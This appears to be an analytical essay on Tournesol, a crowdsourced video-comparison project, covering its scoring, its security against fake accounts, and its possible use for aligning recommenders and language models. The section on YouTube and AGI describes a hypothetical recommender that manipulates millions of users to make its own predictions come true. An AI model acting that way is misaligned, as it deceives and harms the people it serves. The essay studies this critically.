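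But someone has to decide who the experts are. A verified university address shows only where a person works or studies, and a physics professor may know no more about nutrition than anyone else. Expert accounts would also be more valuable to hackers and to companies promoting their products. In 2022 the team was planning a milder option, displaying the votes of groups such as journalists and subject experts separately. Viewers could then see where experts disagree with the crowd, and the association would not have to build its view of expertise into a single score.

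The later *Tournesol* paper discusses delegation, which would let contributors hand their votes to someone they trust. This could help people who care about a topic but have no time to compare videos, and it might bring in expertise without an official list of experts. Delegation would also concentrate power. If 200 people delegated to one popular science YouTuber, a hacker who broke into that account would control 200 votes. A cap on delegated votes would limit both the damage and much of the benefit.

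### What nobody has measured

The team has not measured whether people who see Tournesol's recommendations watch different videos, learn more or are happier with how they spend their time. This is the biggest gap in the evidence. People who install the extension are probably already interested in better recommendations, so simply comparing them with other people would prove little. A fair test would show the recommendations to a random selection of willing users and track what they and the remaining volunteers watched over several months.

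The team also has not checked the scores against independent judgments of quality. Fact-checkers or subject experts could judge a sample of videos without seeing the scores. The sample would need to include videos that Tournesol ranks low or has never scored, because agreement on the best-known science channels would be easy to get and would not mean much. Even good agreement on accuracy would not show whether the videos should be widely recommended, since that also depends on their importance and their effects on different audiences.

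Comparing videos may change how contributors reason, an effect the founders were studying in 2021. They were inspired by an earlier project, WeBuildAI, whose participants reported that helping to design an algorithm had improved their ethical judgment. Such an improvement would be a real benefit even if no platform ever used the scores, but self-reports are weak evidence for it.

No outside study of the dataset seems to have been published, and substantial criticism in French, the language of Hoang's channel, is also hard to find. Hoang treated Tournesol's quality as an open question in 2022, when he spoke of what would follow "once Tournesol is shown to be performant and robust at identifying top content".

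## Could Tournesol's judgments help to align AI?

The founders always intended the database for use beyond Tournesol's own website, for chatbots and content moderation as well as recommendations. They argued in the white paper, *Tournesol*, that collecting secure human judgments is "the first step towards safe and ethical large-scale algorithms".

### Why secure data would come first

Tournesol's founders concluded that "any algorithm trained on uncontrolled data must not be trusted". Machine-learning algorithms get their behaviour from examples, so whoever supplies the examples has some control over the behaviour. A language model trained on discriminatory text will tend to produce more of it. The most influential algorithms of 2021 learned mostly from material that users had put online, and anyone can add to that material. A company that wants a recommender to promote its video could have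 thousands of fake accounts watch it to the end.

Better software can filter out some bad examples. Several of the founders had worked on Byzantine-resilient learning, which studies methods that still work when some data sources are hostile. These methods have limits. Suppose eleven sources each report a number, with honest reports near 10 and hostile reports of 1,000. The median stays near 10 with five hostile sources but jumps to 1,000 with six, and nothing in the numbers shows which group is lying. False reports are even harder to detect when the honest reports vary widely. Some of the protection therefore has to come from outside the data, which is why Tournesol checks email addresses and uses vouches.

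The founders went much further, arguing that "there can currently be no safe learning algorithm" because safe algorithms need safe data and nobody had a large, secure dataset of ethical judgments. This doesn't follow. The argument shows only that an algorithm needs trustworthy data for its own task, which may not include ethical judgments. Software that learns to find fractures in a hospital's own X-rays, for example, needs trustworthy images and diagnoses, but not opinions about which videos deserve an audience.

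Even a recommender could get secure judgments without Tournesol. YouTube could hire people, verify their identities and have them compare videos, as chatbot developers pay people to compare answers. Fake accounts would be less of a threat to such a dataset than to an open website. But the company would choose both the raters and the questions, and the public would have no say. Tournesol gives the public a say through its openness, which also makes it hard to secure.

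The answer also depends on how strictly one reads "uncontrolled". Tournesol accepts judgments from unverified accounts but limits their influence. If any such input makes an algorithm untrustworthy, an algorithm trained on Tournesol's data is untrustworthy. If limiting the influence is enough, other datasets with similar limits might also qualify.

An algorithm that decides what billions of people see needs a stated aim, which should be hard to corrupt. Secure judgments would still help to provide one, but they would not be enough, because honest contributors can be wrong and an algorithm can pursue honest scores in harmful ways. The founders accepted this in 2021, when they called using the scores for alignment "arguably the most challenging" problem the project raises.

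### A voice for health agencies and the press

The founders also made a political argument about what they call intermediate bodies, the institutions that mediate between individuals in a large society. Lawmakers, journalists, teachers and public health officials all spend much of their time deciding which messages to hold back, pass on or amplify. The founders think online platforms have taken over this role. Twitter, Facebook and YouTube banned Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol without waiting for a court. During the COVID-19 pandemic, platforms had to decide what counted as health misinformation, often months before the World Health Organization (WHO) did.

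No health agency can review videos at the speed of a platform, which makes billions of decisions a minute. The founders hoped that Tournesol would let people in such institutions judge a manageable number of videos, and that algorithms would then apply those judgments at scale.

The current system only partly fits this aim, because it gives votes to people and not to institutions. An employee with a verified WHO address starts with the same trust as a student with a verified university address. An agency could ask its staff to take part, but then a large agency would have more influence than a small one with the same expertise. Governments are intermediate bodies too, and some would like to hide criticism. The caps on each contributor would limit the influence of one dishonest official, but not of a ministry with 500 verified addresses, if Tournesol's managers had accepted its domain.

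### Could YouTube's algorithm become generally intelligent?

Hoang had a more dramatic reason to start with YouTube. According to *Tournesol, YouTube and AI Risk*, an early 2021 post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, he thought YouTube's algorithm had a high probability of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within about ten years. AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The post gives this a lower probability but treats it as worth discussing. Better recommendations are very profitable, and Google could afford enormous models. YouTube also had a huge stock of training data, with users uploading 500 hours of video every minute, covering almost every kind of human behaviour.

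A single recommendation has little power, but YouTube made recommendations to about two billion users. The author worried that an algorithm rewarded for good predictions might learn to make its predictions come true. For example, it could show millions of people a video predicting that a share price is about to collapse. They would sell, and the price would fall as predicted.

Hoang (2021) returned to the subject that September in *Pathways*, after Google said it was developing a "general purpose intelligence system". In polls attached to the post, he put the chance of human-level AI by 2025 at 40%. He was 99% sure that a recommendation algorithm could become an AGI.

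One of several objections from readers of the LessWrong post was that a generally intelligent recommender might cost more to run than it earned. The language model GPT-3 cost about 6 cents per thousand tokens (fragments of words), while a YouTuber earned 1 to 3 cents per ad view, and such a recommender would probably need a far larger model. The author replied that YouTube's own revenue was the relevant figure, and that they didn't have enough information to decide. The commenter then estimated that a model 100 times larger would have to bring in about 30 times the revenue, and called this implausible. But GPT-3 was a lot better than GPT-2, which was about 100 times smaller, and the commenter ended up "no longer so sure".

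The same commenter noted that YouTube wasn't trying to build an AGI, so a company that was trying would probably build one first. The author agreed. Someone else asked how much it mattered that the algorithm could only recommend existing videos. The author relayed Hoang's answer that YouTube has so much content that something close to almost any broad request already exists. This is a fair point about influencing people, but it is less convincing about research or engineering, where the useful next step may be something nobody has filmed.

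Hoang's ten years run until about 2031, but the route he expected, in which YouTube's recommender would grow into a general model, already looks wrong. Google built a general model separately and then adapted it for YouTube. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from Google DeepMind and YouTube started with a Gemini 1.5 language model and gave every video a short code, called a Semantic ID. They trained the model on video descriptions and watch histories until it could generate the codes of videos a person might click on next. By October 2025, YouTube was using the model to pick candidate long videos and Shorts, which other software then ranked.

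YouTube probably uses language models for ranking as well. In the conference talk *Teaching Gemini to Speak YouTube*, Tandon (2025) discussed adapting Gemini for both retrieval and ranking. *Tokens are All You Need* (2026) reports that YouTube's engineers added Semantic IDs to a production ranking model, but a ranking model can use these IDs without being a language model.

The commenter was therefore right about YouTube's lack of intent, and partly right about cost, which has limited the size of YouTube's language models but not prevented their use. The model that He and colleagues tested has about 4.2 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, and uses only 900 million of them at a time. Training it took less than 55% of the computation that YouTube's older model needed. Running it for billions of users was harder. According to ZenML's *Large Recommender Models* (2025), a software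 company's summary of the project, YouTube had to cut serving costs by more than 95%.

Another commenter doubted the worry about self-fulfilling predictions, because a model trained to predict past data can't change that data, so training doesn't reward it for influencing anyone. He and colleagues' experiments on model size fit this description, since they trained on seven days of viewing and tested on the eighth. But YouTube keeps training the production model on new data, and what people watch depends partly on what YouTube has shown them. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) found that YouTube's own ranking had an advantage at predicting which video a person watched, and gives YouTube's earlier placement of the video as one possible reason. A loop like this could reinforce people's habits even if the model has no general intelligence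 or plan.

The LessWrong author also made a case for Tournesol that doesn't depend on AGI. Value learning, the study of how AI systems can infer what people want, needs realistic data. Researchers could use Tournesol's judgments to compare value-learning methods, or train a model to predict the scores and then examine what it had learned. Real mistakes and attacks in the data would show which assumptions are realistic. This case has held up better than the AGI forecast, since the data exist and anyone can download them. But as a benchmark, the dataset can only show whether a method predicts people's comparisons, not whether those comparisons reflect what people value.

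### From scores to recommendations

YouTube's engineers would have an obvious place to put Tournesol's scores. In the system that He and colleagues describe, a handcrafted reward determines how likely each click is to be used in training, and the engineers could raise the reward for videos with high scores. They could also change the ranking directly, for example by ordering videos by

predicted minutes watched + λ × Tournesol score

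where λ sets how much the score matters. Imagine a viewer who would probably watch a comedy sketch for 8 minutes and a topology lecture for 1 minute, and suppose the sketch has a score of 10 and the lecture 60. With λ at 0.05, the sketch wins by 8.5 to 4. With λ at 0.2, the lecture wins by 13 to 10, even though this viewer would probably close it after a minute.

A global score is the same for everyone, but a recommendation is for one person. A small λ changes little, and a large λ makes the algorithm recommend the same few videos to everyone. A better system would learn which good videos suit which viewers. The founders left open how to do this.

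They also worried about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people or algorithms optimise it. Part of the problem is statistical. Suppose each score is a video's true quality plus a random error, and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread. If a video scores 4 points above average, its expected true quality is only 2 points above average. An algorithm that searches millions of videos for the highest scores will therefore pick many whose scores were inflated by random error. Solidago reduces this problem by holding scores near zero until enough people have judged a video. That doesn't help with errors that contributors share, such as a common misconception about nutrition.

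People would respond to the scores too. A high Tournesol score is worth little money today, but it could be worth a great deal if YouTube used the scores. Video makers would then have reason to recruit their fans as contributors or buy verified accounts. They would also copy the style of successful videos, which would be welcome if they copied the clear explanations, but less so if they copied only the calm voice and the diagrams. A lack of manipulation today is therefore weak evidence that the scores would stay reliable if a platform adopted them.

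Tournesol has covered about 35,000 of YouTube's billions of videos, fewer than one in 28,000, so most videos have no score. In 2021 the founders suggested predicting the missing scores from each video's channel, description or captions, which they thought would probably require a larger database. Semantic IDs could be more informative, since they draw on a video's content and YouTube trains them so that videos people often watch together get similar codes. But a hoax and a careful rebuttal of it may share a subject, a vocabulary and much of their audience, so a model that relied on such similarities could give the hoax some of the rebuttal's good score.

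YouTube's newer models may make this gap harder to close because they recommend a wider range of videos. When He and colleagues counted the different videos that made up 95% of the recommendations shown to users, the language model's count was 2.6 times the older model's for long videos and 13 times for Shorts. This is good for niche creators, but it spreads viewers across many more videos than volunteers could ever judge.

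### Preferences and volitions

Tournesol's founders would like algorithms to follow people's volitions, meaning what they would prefer to prefer, over their impulses. For example, someone may click on a video about a celebrity feud at midnight but wish they preferred to go to bed. The founders accept that many of Tournesol's comparisons are not volitions, because contributors won't always have thought through what would happen if millions of people saw a video.

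Tournesol's main question leads contributors to judge somewhat less impulsively, but it concerns other people's viewing as well as their own. A contributor may sincerely believe that everyone should see more videos about climate change but, even on reflection, not want to watch them every evening. The scores may therefore reflect what people want for society more than what they want for themselves.

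The response times and slider movements that Tournesol logs are weak clues to volitions by themselves, because a contributor who pauses for 40 seconds may be thinking hard or may be distracted. Researchers would need to check them against other evidence. For example, they could show contributors the best arguments against their first judgment, ask again a week later, and see whether the slower judgments changed less often.

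*Solidago*, the 2024 paper on the scoring software by Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, still listed learning volitions as future work. It referred to a 2023 paper by Mohamed Lechiakh and Alexandre Maurer, *Volition Learning: What Would You Prefer to Prefer?* Maurer had also co-written the white paper. Hoang and his co-authors also cited evidence, not drawn from Tournesol's own contributors, that more thoughtful judgments are less likely to exclude people from other groups. They suggested that comparisons may encourage such judgments.

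### Training language models on the scores

In the long run, the founders hoped to use the database to build "ethical language models", which would consistently produce text that is beneficial to share with the public or with particular people. They called how to do this a "very open research challenge". One option would be to train a model to predict a video's score from its transcript, then train a chatbot to write text that gets high predicted scores. Nobody seems to have published an attempt.

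Tournesol's data are poorly suited to aligning chatbots. A score applies to a whole video, so it doesn't show which sentences in a 20-minute transcript were accurate or helpful. It also reflects the pictures, the presenter and the number of people who have judged the video. Contributors are mainly asked what should reach a wide audience, whereas a chatbot usually answers one person, who may need advice about a rash that would be useless to almost everyone else. By contrast, when chatbot developers pay people to compare two answers to the same question, each judgment concerns the kind of text the model has to produce.

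The database is also tiny by industry standards. The YouTube model in He and colleagues' paper trains on about 250 million examples a day, so it gets through as many examples as Tournesol's 190,000 comparisons in about 66 seconds. YouTube's examples come from what people watch, filtered by signs of engagement and satisfaction, so they require no extra effort from viewers. A considered comparison may well be worth more than a click, but it would have to be worth an enormous number of clicks to make up the difference.

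Tournesol's judgments might be more useful for testing language models than for training them. Researchers could give a model the transcripts of two videos, ask it which deserves a wider audience, and compare its answers with those of contributors. A few thousand well-judged pairs would be enough. The contributors' biases would still affect the results, and a model might have seen the public scores during training.

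### Would a platform use the scores?

Hoang told VentureBeat that even after Tournesol had proved itself, persuading large companies to use its scores would be "a huge challenge". YouTube's published results help explain why. *Tokens are All You Need* reports that a change to the ranking of recommendations beside and below videos raised "satisfied engagement" by 0.09% across the site, and the engineers regarded gains of this size as substantial shifts in daily behaviour. A 0.1% drop in the same measure from giving weight to Tournesol's scores would more than cancel that gain. YouTube's managers would certainly notice the loss, though they might accept it for better information or a better reputation.

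A platform can be willing to act on crowd votes. X, for example, lets users' ratings decide which Community Notes it displays. Hoang and colleagues called the system inspiring because its governance is transparent and the company has no special right to intervene. But they also cited a 2023 study that found the notes arrived too slowly to reduce the spread of misinformation, and a *Wired* report from the same year that disinformation groups had infiltrated the system. Another weakness is the influence of the most active raters.

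Community Notes is only a partly encouraging precedent for Tournesol. Twitter, now X, built it in-house, so it never had to give influence to an outside association. Tournesol's scores would also change which videos people see, whereas a note leaves the post where it is. The reported infiltration is also a concern, because crowd votes become a more attractive target once a platform acts on them.

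Legislation could give platforms a stronger reason to cooperate. In 2022 Hoang told VentureBeat that the proposals then under discussion did not go far enough. He mentioned the European Union's proposed AI Act, whose wording on recommenders had softened in later drafts, and a US bill on slowing the spread of harmful content, which had stalled in Congress. He also complained that outsiders could not audit the large algorithms. A right to audit would let researchers compare what YouTube recommends with what Tournesol's contributors recommend, but it wouldn't oblige YouTube to change its recommendations.

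By 2024 Hoang and his colleagues described their work more modestly. The white paper had presented Tournesol as a possible "essential foundation for any safe and ethical large-scale algorithm". The Solidago paper offers "an appealing foundation" for communities that want to score things together, and describes the software as one contribution to the tools for governing algorithms. It compares Solidago with earlier projects in which people helped to decide who should receive donated food or kidneys. This version depends much less on YouTube, since any group with a list of options to rank could use the code without a platform's permission.
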